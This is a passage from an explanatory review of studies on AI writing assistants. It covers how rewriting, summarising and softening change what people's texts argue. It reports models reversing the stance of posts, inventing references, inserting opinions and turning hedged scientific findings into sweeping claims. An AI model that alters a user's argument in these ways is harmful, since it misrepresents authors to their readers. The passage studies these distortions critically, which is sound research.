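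The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but people with access chose how to use it. The researchers grouped them by that choice, according to the Abdulhai and colleagues project page. The 28 light users asked the model for information or feedback, or ignored it, while the 27 heavy users had it write a large part of the essay. People without a strong view about money might be more inclined to hand over the writing, and also more likely to end up neutral, whatever the model did.

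The light users' essays were spread across the embedding map much like the control group's, and the two groups rated their own essays similarly. If the light users' essays were also neutral about as often as the control group's, the increase among all 55 people with access would be only about a third. That is the comparison random assignment supports, and with groups this small, an increase of that size could well be due to chance.

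The published transcripts also leave it unclear whether the neutrality came from the users or the model. One heavy user asked for ideas, then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The researchers describe the finished essay as balanced, but the user had asked for that balance. The user may have got it from the model, though, since one of the ideas the model had offered was that money matters less to happiness once basic needs are met.

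Heavy users reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone. This fits the worry that authors will sign texts that don't quite represent them. But the study is only indirect evidence about rewriting, because most heavy users had no finished argument for the model to distort.

### Posts that models improved

Tsirtsis and colleagues used finished texts, and their system prompt (a standing instruction that applies to every request) told the models to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The experiment covered nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and 13 contested topics. In one task, the models edited Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump, and the user's request was to improve the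 post, polish it or make it more engaging. In the other, they turned one-sentence arguments on topics such as gun control and the death penalty into posts.

The researchers scored opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They calculated the average embedding of human-written texts already labelled "for" and of those labelled "against", then scored each new text by which average its embedding was closer to. They combined the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score correctly classified between 82% and 92% of the human-written Twitter posts, depending on the topic.

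The bias, β, is the rewrite's score minus the original's. One feminist had posted, wryly, that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a proud declaration that advocating equality makes the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, so β was 0.261.

A single β is weak evidence about a model, so the researchers averaged β over balanced sets of posts for and against each topic. This average estimates directional bias, which is drift that tends towards the same side across many texts. If a model only made every post more forceful, supporters' scores would rise, opponents' scores would fall, and the two effects would roughly cancel out.

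The shifts in stance didn't cancel out. Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to five of the six Twitter topics and less favourable to atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although for a few combinations of model and topic the bias was too small to distinguish from zero. In the task with one-sentence arguments, the models also shifted texts in favour of gun control.

### Rewrites that changed sides

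Before calculating these averages, Tsirtsis and colleagues removed every rewrite whose score had crossed 0.5. They reasoned that people would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts what they meant. The remaining bias therefore consists of shifts a writer could easily miss, in posts that still take the writer's side. Removing those rewrites also makes the estimates conservative, because most had crossed in the direction of the bias.

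The table shows how often this happened with Gemma 3 12B and with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment. The last two rows come from the task with one-sentence arguments.

| Topic | Gemma: for to against | Gemma: against to for | Luna: for to against | Luna: against to for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
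| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

According to the scores, Gemma turned three in five of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it. The main estimate for that topic excludes these, and the remaining posts may be unusual, perhaps because they were more explicit. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the posts that switched sides included, and the overall pattern was much the same.

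Some crossings come from missed sarcasm. One Twitter user mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version presented the alarm as sincere and ended with a hashtag calling for climate action. Other crossings are probably scoring errors, since the score also puts some human posts on the wrong side. But the errors would have to be extremely lopsided to produce 61% in one direction and less than 1% in the other.

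### Politics, good cheer or the model's own opinion

Some of these figures are consistent with political bias. But Gemma made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which suggests that part of the effect comes from an upbeat tone. A model that tries to make a post more engaging may well make it more upbeat, and an upbeat post about a politician will look like support. Tone doesn't explain the death penalty results, where far more arguments changed from support to opposition than the other way.

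A more respectful tone might explain the shift on atheism, since being respectful about religion can look a lot like opposing atheism. Gemma rewrote a post joking that Jesus "wasn't real" as a tribute to a story that continues to inspire people, and the post's score for atheism fell from 0.757 to 0.108.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether the models were inserting their own opinions. They asked models to write a statement about each topic, scored the statements in the same way, and compared the scores with the bias in the edits. The correlation was .41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in bias. The models also resemble one another on most topics, so this figure rests on fewer independent observations than it may seem. Atheism was the exception again, because the models expressed favourable opinions of it when asked directly but tended to edit posts against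 it, so a test of stated opinions alone would have predicted the wrong direction of bias.

To test whether the scores measure only tone, the researchers added lines such as "You strongly support conservative views" to Gemma's instructions. As these lines went from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, the bias in favour of Clinton grew and the bias in favour of Trump shrank. With the conservative lines, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. The scores therefore respond to changes of opinion, but they may also respond to tone, and the test can't show how much of the bias under neutral instructions is due to tone.

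The scores also don't cover most of what makes up an argument. One post quoted the biblical commandments against murder, adultery and theft. Ministral's rewrite added that God's law protects us, and the score for atheism fell from 0.242 to 0.065. The rewrite also dropped the commandment against adultery, a change that a score for atheism doesn't measure.

Findings about individual models are less certain than the general pattern. *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (Price, 2026) summarised an earlier version of the experiment, which tested four models and in which Qwen3-8B stayed largely neutral. In the latest version, 30% of Qwen3-8B's rewrites of posts against feminism crossed to the other side, and only 1.3% crossed in the opposite direction.

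### Readers instead of software

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, avoided the problems of software by using human raters. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or just a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and guessed what the writers were like.

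On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Averaged over 20 scales, ratings moved by 10.5 points when the model had only the rating of agreement to work from, but by 6.0 when it had to "improve" the writer's paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" it. The student essays were all about self-driving cars, but these proposals covered 100 different issues and Tsirtsis and colleagues covered 13 topics, so it is less likely that the findings are limited to one subject.

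Readers can confuse style with meaning too. They rated the AI versions 9.5 points clearer, and across all the paragraphs, clearer ones also tended to seem more extreme. A muddled paragraph may seem mild only because its author's view is hard to make out. If so, the clearer version reveals a view that was already there. Many of the writers would agree, since they preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and, in about half of those, said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. It's hard to know how far to trust this, because the same writers generally disliked the idea of AI making their political views seem more extreme.

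They also edited only 23% of the AI versions, and most of those edits were minor. This makes it a little less safe to assume that people will catch a rewrite that reverses their position. But people about to publish under their own name may read more carefully than study participants.

Different tasks may explain why these results seem to contradict the neutral essays in the money study. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the models received the writer's position and had to express it, while some heavy users in the money study asked for ideas on an open question. A model may well sharpen a view it has been given and hedge when it has to supply one.

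Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance helped little, if at all. Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to do so in a follow-up with 769 new writers. Writers had seemed 7.4 points more extreme without the instruction and seemed 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could be chance (p = .08). The models there worked from bullet points, so the instruction might do more for a finished draft.

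A method that worked better was to have the model write several versions and use software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one it predicted readers would see as closest to the writer's own stance. This reduced the effect to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI version to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected versions also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI versions did. A developer who trains models on what writers like would therefore have some reason to leave the distortion in.

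### Light polishing and stronger models

The best evidence that polishing can be nearly harmless comes from Wu and colleagues, who had 11 models judge whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim, before and after the claim was rewritten. Correcting grammar or improving fluency made little difference to the verdicts. Requests for a more cautious tone, which for example turned "46.6%" into "approximately 46.6%", raised the models' estimates that the evidence supported the claim. For claims that the evidence contradicted, the increase was 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of this increase may be reasonable, since a vaguer claim is harder to refute. An unchanged verdict is only indirect evidence of unchanged meaning, and a sentence full of percentages leaves a rewriter less room to change the meaning than an opinion does. Still, the small effect of grammar and fluency edits fits the essay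 study, where grammar edits without expert comments also produced small shifts.

Most of the models in the editing experiment were small, so the results might not apply to the ones people use now, but larger models did not always do better. Llama's model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) moved 52% of the posts against feminism to the other side, and its 70-billion-parameter model moved 42%. Gemma's share also fell with size, from 61% to 51%, but Qwen's rose from 30% with 8 billion parameters to 36% with 32 billion. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o, which were among the leading chat models when Röttger and colleagues began their study in June 2025, all distorted readers' impressions by nearly the same amount.

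GPT-5.6 Luna is the closest of these models to those people use in late 2026, though stronger ones have come out since. It moved far fewer Twitter posts across the midpoint than Gemma 3 12B did, and on atheism the few that crossed moved slightly more often towards support. But on gun control, it turned 21% of the opposing arguments into posts that scored as supportive, and fewer than 1% of the supportive arguments into posts that scored as opposing.

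## Simplified arguments: what summaries and shortened versions leave out

A rewrite can keep a writer on the same side of a question and still lose much of the case for it. This is especially likely when a model shortens a text, because something has to go. Here is an invented argument of 37 words:

> In a trial at four schools, starting an hour later gave pupils more sleep, except those with long bus rides. More sleep probably helps pupils learn. The city should therefore let its schools start an hour later.

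A model could shorten it in four steps, each of which looks like ordinary tidying:

1. *A hedge goes.* "More sleep helps pupils learn." The author now sounds certain of something they thought only probable.
2. *A finding about a sample becomes a general truth.* "Starting an hour later gives pupils more sleep, except those with long bus rides." Without the four schools, nobody can ask whether they resemble the city's.
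3. *An exception disappears.* "Starting an hour later gives pupils more sleep." A parent whose child has a long bus ride would now expect a benefit that the trial didn't find.
4. *Two premises merge and the inference is hidden.* "Starting an hour later helps pupils sleep and learn, so the city should allow it." The author had inferred better learning from longer sleep. It now looks like a second benefit that somebody observed.

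The last version has 15 words and is easy to remember, but a critic would have trouble finding the weak step in it.

### Shorter, denser and rated more persuasive

Models often shorten arguments without being asked to. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six models only to improve arguments. The texts were 402 student essays, three successive drafts of 86 others (apparently the essays on self-driving cars that Abdulhai and colleagues used), and 89 very short arguments in English and German. Two of the models wrote barely legible text, so the results come from the other four, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

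The models shortened the longer texts by roughly 5% to 37% on average. They lengthened the very short ones by about 40%, apparently to add detail.

Llama shortened texts mainly by merging sentences. In a typical longer text, it merged sentences three to eight times and deleted a whole sentence less than once. The number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises fell by 2.5 to 8.9 per text. But the classifier labels whole sentences and would count two premises joined by "and" as one, so Llama didn't necessarily remove that many premises. Huber and Niklaus suspect that merging explains much of the drop. If so, most of the reasons are still there, but it may be harder to see which one supports which.

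The rhetorical structure also became flatter. The researchers measured this with software that links neighbouring stretches of text by relations such as evidence or contrast until the whole text forms a tree. A deep tree might contain evidence for a reason for a claim, whereas a shallow one mostly sets points side by side. The trees became shallower in all the longer collections. But a shorter text tends to have a shallower tree anyway, so it's unclear how much of the flattening goes beyond the effect of shortening.

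The shorter texts weren't necessarily easier to read. The smaller models improved reading-ease scores, but the larger ones made them worse, and Llama in particular used more words of four to six syllables. Huber and Niklaus conclude that readability doesn't suffer, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. *Not too long do read* (2025) similarly reports that very short summaries of scientific papers can be less readable than the abstracts they condense.

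Persuasiveness ratings rose for nearly every combination of model and collection. However, the ratings came from a language model instructed to act as a lecturer in a writing class and score each text from 1 to 5, considering its rhetoric, credibility, overall effectiveness and treatment of opposing views. The study therefore doesn't show that the rewrites changed anyone's mind. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the rewrite 79% of the time, but people can prefer a text without finding it convincing.

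Huber and Niklaus also conclude that the meaning of the texts did not change, but their software measured features such as sentiment, grammar and structure, and never compared the claims in the two versions. When they read ten texts from each collection, they found that Llama sometimes invented references in essays that already cited sources, which changes the content. They also criticise Llama for keeping a doubtful point about self-driving cars that get confused and drive down stairs, though a writer who wanted a faithful rewrite would want that point kept.

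### Conclusions survive better than reasons

Elaraby and Litman (2026), in *ARC*, measured more directly what summaries leave out. They had eight models summarise 1,049 Canadian legal opinions and 40 papers on computer graphics. Earlier researchers had marked the parts of the arguments in these texts. A language model broke the important parts into single facts, and a model then classified each fact as included, omitted or misstated in each summary.

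One court opinion concerned a warrant to search a house for weapons after an attempted armed robbery. The summary kept one of three facts about the issue before the court, one of three about the court's reasoning, and all of the conclusion. Its score was the average of these three fractions, (1/3 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or about 0.56. A reader would learn that the court upheld the warrant, but not what the police were looking for or what test the judge applied.

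In their summaries, the models omitted 28% to 56% of the important facts, depending on the model and the collection, and misstated fewer than 6%. In the legal opinions, most models covered conclusions better than reasons, and their coverage of the issues was weakest. Omitting reasons matters more for a stranger's argument on a forum, which readers have no other grounds to accept, than for a court ruling, which binds people whether or not they know the reasons.

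The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally omitted less, but stronger models may still omit a lot. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about cancer papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers each, but GPT-5 left out something the experts had included in 67 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 68. Checking only for false statements would have missed these omissions, though some of them may have been trivial.

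Summaries of everyday arguments may leave out personal experience. *Distilling arguments* (Gurjar, 2025), a University of Illinois thesis, found that models tend to emphasise factual elements when they summarise arguments, although this varied a great deal by topic. A related study of ChangeMyView discussions, *ArgCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025), used GPT-4o mini to reduce each side's comments to a list of key points. Two of the researchers checked about 130 arguments. One found that the model had missed at least one point in 15.7% of them, and the other found 17.1%. They often disagreed about which ones (kappa was 0.33), so even careful readers don't agree on what a summary must contain.

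Gurjar and colleagues also suggest that testimony and rhetorical statements might matter less than facts when picking out key points. That assumption could be a serious mistake on ChangeMyView, where the challenger who won a delta in the discussion of speed limits did so by describing what it's like to come up behind a much slower car. A summary limited to facts might well leave that out. But they explore summarising as a defence against AI-written propaganda, and losing the rhetoric could help with that.

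### From the people studied to everybody

Lost scope is easiest to check in scientific papers, because researchers usually specify whom they studied and for how long. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Most were of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest were of 100 full medical articles. Two experts checked whether each text contained a generalised conclusion, meaning a claim about a whole category without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation.

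In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and the trial's conclusion made no general claim that the drug was safe.

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did.

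| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Every model in the table except Claude generalised more often when asked for accuracy. Across the whole study, the request raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but DeepSeek's is very large. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies is like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. Models may also not treat a broader claim as an inaccuracy, but that would explain only why the instruction failed to help, not why it did harm. They tested just one wording, so a more specific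 request, such as "keep the past tense and say who took part", might work better.

The paper describes Claude as the exception among the newer models because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. That is a bit generous, since with the plain request, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries of the medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, twice the number of abstracts that did.

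Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with those that specialists had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The specialists didn't generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the specialists'. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", and the researchers come close to saying the same, but odds exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had generalised, for instance, the models' figure would be about 68%, a little over twice as many. The specialists were also writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have generalised more.

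Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that how bad these changes are depends on what the summary is for. Some look harmless, such as changing "bariatric surgery was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which was enough for a summary to count as broader.

### Do readers notice the difference?

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether small changes in wording affect readers. They showed 432 people one-sentence research conclusions written as general claims, in the past tense or with a hedge, and collected 100 sets of ratings from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale, conclusions seemed to apply less widely in the past tense (by 0.36 points) and with a hedge (by 0.30) than as general claims. These effects are modest, but they mean that changing the tense can change how broadly readers interpret a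 conclusion.

Limiting a claim by putting it in the past tense raised its credibility very slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedges lowered it by 0.14. The type of hedge may matter, because many people who explained their preferences thought "might" was too vague but approved of "the study suggests".

The same study gives some reason to think the problem persists in models newer than those of early 2025. When asked how best to report a moderate, statistically significant effect, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare general claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the general claim 52% of the time, and one of its answers gave the reason that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. This is only indirect evidence about how the newer models summarise, because choosing a wording in a survey is a different task from writing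 a summary.

Hedges have also become rarer in researchers' own writing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The timing is consistent with models removing hedges, but the field's habits may also have changed for other reasons.

### The case for a short version

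Readers who cannot follow an argument either trust the author or give up, and in both cases they do not weigh the reasons. A short version that most people can follow may therefore lead to more reasoning, even if it is less exact. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, granting that general claims can make science more accessible and that the public wants to know what a result means for them now, not just what happened to the people in the sample.

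This is a good argument for short texts, but it doesn't justify most of the losses described above, because hedges and limits take up little room. The argument about school hours fits into 27 words with all of them intact:

> In a four-school trial, starting school an hour later gave pupils without long bus rides more sleep. That probably helps them learn, so the city should allow later starts.

This is 27% shorter than the original, well within the range that Huber and Niklaus found. Cutting it to 15 words does mean losing substance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the reader, but it is much harder to claim that a version that hides the inference helps people reason. Readers of that version are also trusting the author, and may not realise it.

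### What a reader can recover

Readers can often supply a missing premise if the rest of the argument depends on it. If a summary gave only the finding about sleep and the advice to the city, most people would guess that the author thinks sleep is good for pupils. They might also suspect that a sweeping claim has exceptions, since most do, but they couldn't guess that the exception here concerns bus rides.

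When a summary drops an author's hedges or the details of a study's sample, readers can't tell that anything is missing. "More sleep helps pupils learn" could come from an author who was certain or from one who was guessing, and the trial behind it could have covered four schools or four hundred. These omissions matter most where people disagree mainly about how likely something is, as they do about the risks of AI. Readers also can't recover an independent reason that the summary left out, because the remaining argument makes sense without it.

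The original text would show what a summary leaves out, but people read summaries to avoid reading the original, and a fluent summary gives them little reason to look. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), experts who compared summaries of medical research valued clarifications such as "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". But they also named the "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of the summaries they suspected AI had written.

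The author is in a better position than the reader to check a summary, because checking requires both the original and the summary, and the reader usually has only the summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty that would serve as a checklist, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact.

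## Softened arguments: experiments with more courteous wording

When models soften an argument, they tend to add hedges, thanks, sympathy and sometimes agreement, whereas they tend to drop hedges when they shorten one. Someone who asks for a more courteous version of a reply usually wants the other person to keep reading, and there is decent evidence that the right wording helps. But the courteous words the model picks also determine whether the reply still makes the same argument.

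### The language of receptiveness

Most of this research builds on an idea from *Conversational receptiveness* (Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, 2020), which defines the term as using language to show that one is willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. People can do this while disagreeing completely. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to receive personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In an experiment, readers saw writers who followed a short "receptiveness recipe" as more desirable future collaborators and their messages as more persuasive, though that doesn't show that the messages changed anyone's mind.

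Receptiveness is different from politeness. *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* reports a correlation of only 0.18 between the two. According to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School, people often confuse them and, when told to sound more receptive, become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said.

*Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* describes how researchers updated the software they use to score receptiveness. They used 2,860 short replies that people had written to someone they disagreed with about police confrontations with minority suspects or universities' handling of sexual assault accusations. Other people who disagreed with the writers rated how receptive each reply was. The software counts certain kinds of phrases in a reply, and the researchers weighted each kind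 so that the total would predict the ratings.

Agreement ("you are right") and acknowledgement ("I understand that") have by far the largest weights, at about 0.26 each, compared with about 0.04 for hedges such as "perhaps" and markers of opinion such as "I think". Negations (−0.07) and words like "just" and "only" (−0.05) lower a reply's score. The software's choice of the more receptive of two replies matched a rater's choice 60.7% of the time, and other raters' choices matched it 60.6% of the time. So the software predicts a rater's judgment about as well as another person does, but people often disagree about what sounds receptive.

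Under these weights, "I understand that you're worried about crime" scores about as high as "you're right about crime", but only the second commits the writer to a claim about crime. A model optimized for a high score would not be steered toward the first. Advice for people has a similar problem. A guide from Northwestern University suggests limiting explanatory words such as "because" and "therefore", which show readers which claim supports which. Their weight in the updated software is only −0.004, so a writer who drops them risks hiding the inference for almost no gain in score.

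### Where courtesy becomes concession

Suppose someone writes that the council should ban cars from the high street because the shops would get more customers. A shopkeeper there replies (the exchange is invented):

> No, they wouldn't. Half my customers drive here, and they'll just go to the retail park.

A model could add an acknowledgement:

> I understand that you want the shops to do well. But they wouldn't get more customers. Half my customers drive here, and they'll just go to the retail park.

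The new sentence only describes what the other person wants, so the shopkeeper has conceded nothing. But an acknowledgement like "I can see why you'd think that" suggests that the belief is reasonable, and the shopkeeper may not think so.

Hedging changes the argument itself:

> I understand that you want the shops to do well. But they might not get more customers. Perhaps half my customers drive here, and some could go to the retail park.

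The shopkeeper was sure of all this and is well placed to know how customers travel. The hedged reply could be true even if the ban were good for trade. "I think they'd lose customers" would have been a safer way to soften the shopkeeper's claim, since readers already know that a reply gives the writer's opinion.

How much a statement of agreement changes the argument depends on what follows "I agree that". The shopkeeper would probably agree that the shops matter to the town, although the original reply didn't say so. "I agree that the street would be nicer without cars" is a real concession, which gives the other side a new reason for the ban. "You're right that a ban could bring in customers, but many of mine drive" concedes the point that the shopkeeper was disputing. All three would count as agreement in the receptiveness score.

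One way to find the concession is to remove the courteous words and check whether the original reply remains. If it does, the only remaining question is whether the author would be willing to assert the added words as a separate claim.

### Softer replies on Reddit

Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, tested this kind of rewriting on about 2,000 replies from four Reddit forums on American politics, climate and Black Lives Matter. Each reply disagreed with the comment it answered, and both were at most 30 words long. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite every reply in six ways: by hedging, acknowledging the other person's feelings, asking for or repeating details, finding common ground, expressing gratitude, or agreeing. Each prompt named the strategy, defined it in a phrase and gave five examples the researchers had written. For comparison, they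 also asked for a plain paraphrase and a version that was simply "more receptive".

People then compared 75 replies with their rewrites by answering eight questions, such as which version would be more likely to make them angry. On a scale from −3 (the original is much more receptive) to 3 (the rewrite is much more receptive), the six strategies' average scores ranged from 1.54 to 1.71. All six scored significantly higher than the paraphrase and the simple request for receptiveness. Agreement had the highest average, but the study was too small to rank the strategies.

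Toxic replies gained the most. Kambhatla and colleagues used software to score toxicity from 0 to 1, and replies that scored 0.7 or more gained 0.39 points more than those below 0.5. Part of this may come from removing the insults, since plain paraphrases also gained 0.27 points more on toxic replies. That difference could be chance, but there were far fewer paraphrases than strategy rewrites to estimate it from. A hostile original is also easier to improve on. The researchers left out replies that scored above 0.9 because they didn't think a model could soften them without significantly changing their meaning.

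The researchers checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning using automated measures, not human ratings. They measured word overlap and embedding similarity, and used an entailment model to look for contradictions between each rewrite and its original. The model found contradictions in 1.3% to 2.8% of the rewrites, depending on the strategy, and in 1.0% of the paraphrases. The rate was highest, at 5.0%, for the prompt that only asked for a more receptive reply, which is probably closest to what an ordinary user would type. But a rewrite can weaken a claim, drop it or add a concession without contradicting the original, so these figures are weak evidence about most kinds of meaning drift.

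Some of the published rewrites reverse the original argument. When one commenter on Reddit said that both parties love America, another user replied that Democrats hate it. All six rewrites of this reply reject that claim. The gratitude version thanks the first commenter and then defends the Democrats against an accusation that commenter never made. The researchers chose which examples to print, so these don't show how common such reversals were.

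Some of the drift came from the instructions. When the prompt asked for "agreement", GPT-4 tended to agree with the comment even if the original reply had opposed it, so the researchers changed the wording to "compromise and agreement". The example rewrites they included in the prompt also lowered the writer's confidence. In one, a reply that called single-issue voting "absolutely ridiculous" became a suggestion that it was perhaps not the best position. This example was in the prompt every time GPT-4 hedged a reply, so it probably encouraged such changes.

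### Training a model to trade content for courtesy

A developer who wants courteous rewrites that keep their content can reward a model for both. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, did this with a small version of Meta's LLaMA. They wanted it to rewrite arguments that were inappropriate for a debate, for example because they were abusive, excessively emotional or hard to follow. For each rewrite, the model received the reward

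r = α × similarity + (1 − α) × appropriateness

where one program scored the rewrite's similarity to the original, another scored its appropriateness, and α set the balance between them. The researchers also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point.

A small change in α, the weight given to similarity over appropriateness, can decide whether a rewrite scores higher than a copy. Suppose an abusive argument scores 0.1 for appropriateness. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, while a courteous text on the same topic might score 0.3 for similarity and 0.95 for appropriateness. With α at 0.5, the copy scores 0.55 overall and the courteous text about 0.63. With α at 0.6, the copy scores 0.64 and the courteous text 0.56.

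The numbers in that example are invented, but the real models showed a similar jump. The table gives results for 225 inappropriate arguments. For the last two columns, people rated how well each rewrite preserved the meaning and separately compared rewrites by overall quality and appropriateness.

| Who rewrote the argument | Appropriate, according to software | Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | Average rank among the six (1 is best) |
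| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model rewarded only for appropriateness | 96% | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Model rewarded more for appropriateness (α = 0.4) | 93% | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Model rewarded equally for both (α = 0.5) | 83% | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Model rewarded more for similarity (α = 0.6) | 37% | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Model before this training | 62% | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| People | 77% | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Raters preferred the least faithful model's rewrites and ranked the most faithful model's last, partly because they weren't asked to consider fidelity. The least faithful model also wrote the most fluent prose, scoring 4.16 out of 5 for fluency compared with 2.89 for the most faithful one. Still, a rewriting tool trained on rankings like these would learn to replace people's arguments.

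The human rewriters also changed a lot, which suggests that the problem lies partly in the task itself. An argument can be inappropriate for what it claims as well as how it is worded. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that when an argument is a single offensive sentence with no bearing on the topic, there may be nothing to rewrite. Raters also noticed that the model they preferred sometimes changed the writer's position, especially in short arguments. In a few cases it reversed the stance, sometimes by changing a "not" to an "is". In others it added counterarguments and concluded that different points of view matter, much as heavy users of a model ended up with neutral essays on money and happiness.

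Nobody asked the original writers what they thought. The researchers acknowledge this and say that changing someone's text without their agreement may be ethically doubtful and that the system isn't ready for real use.

### Live conversations about guns

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,574 Americans discussed gun laws online in October 2022. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who didn't. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3. On every other turn, when that person tried to send a message of more than four words, the program offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one validated the partner's right to a different view ("I can see you care a lot about this issue"), and one was just more polite. The writer could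 send any of these, edit them or keep the original message.

People accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. Polite versions made up 40% of those accepted, and the other two types 30% each. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, meaning willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out. That difference was roughly 6 points in conversations that lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. The people who used the assistant didn't rate the conversation higher, but their reciprocity rose by a similar amount. The researchers detected none of these effects when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

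Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the conversations, and no more in those with the assistant. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that a model can improve a conversation without manipulating anyone into a particular view. The evidence for that narrow point is fairly good, since the researchers assigned the assistant at random and stated in advance that they expected no effect on policy views.

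But the result is about what people believed after the conversation, not whether their messages still expressed what they meant. If GPT-3 made everyone's claims a bit weaker, for example, it would have weakened the case for stricter gun laws in some conversations and the case against them in others, with no overall shift in either direction. A person can also send a message that understates their view without changing their mind. One short chat rarely changes anyone's mind about guns, so even a large change in the messages might have had no visible effect on attitudes.

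The researchers did examine the messages, but only for topic and tone. They used embeddings to group messages by topic and found the same mix of topics before and after rewriting. This check can't detect a change of stance, because "Armed guards make schools safer" and "armed guards make schools more dangerous" would probably both fall under school safety. In the tone analysis, the suggestions that people accepted contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the messages they replaced. The researchers count these changes as improvements in tone, and they may be, but some of them probably changed the content too.

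### Does the softer side lose?

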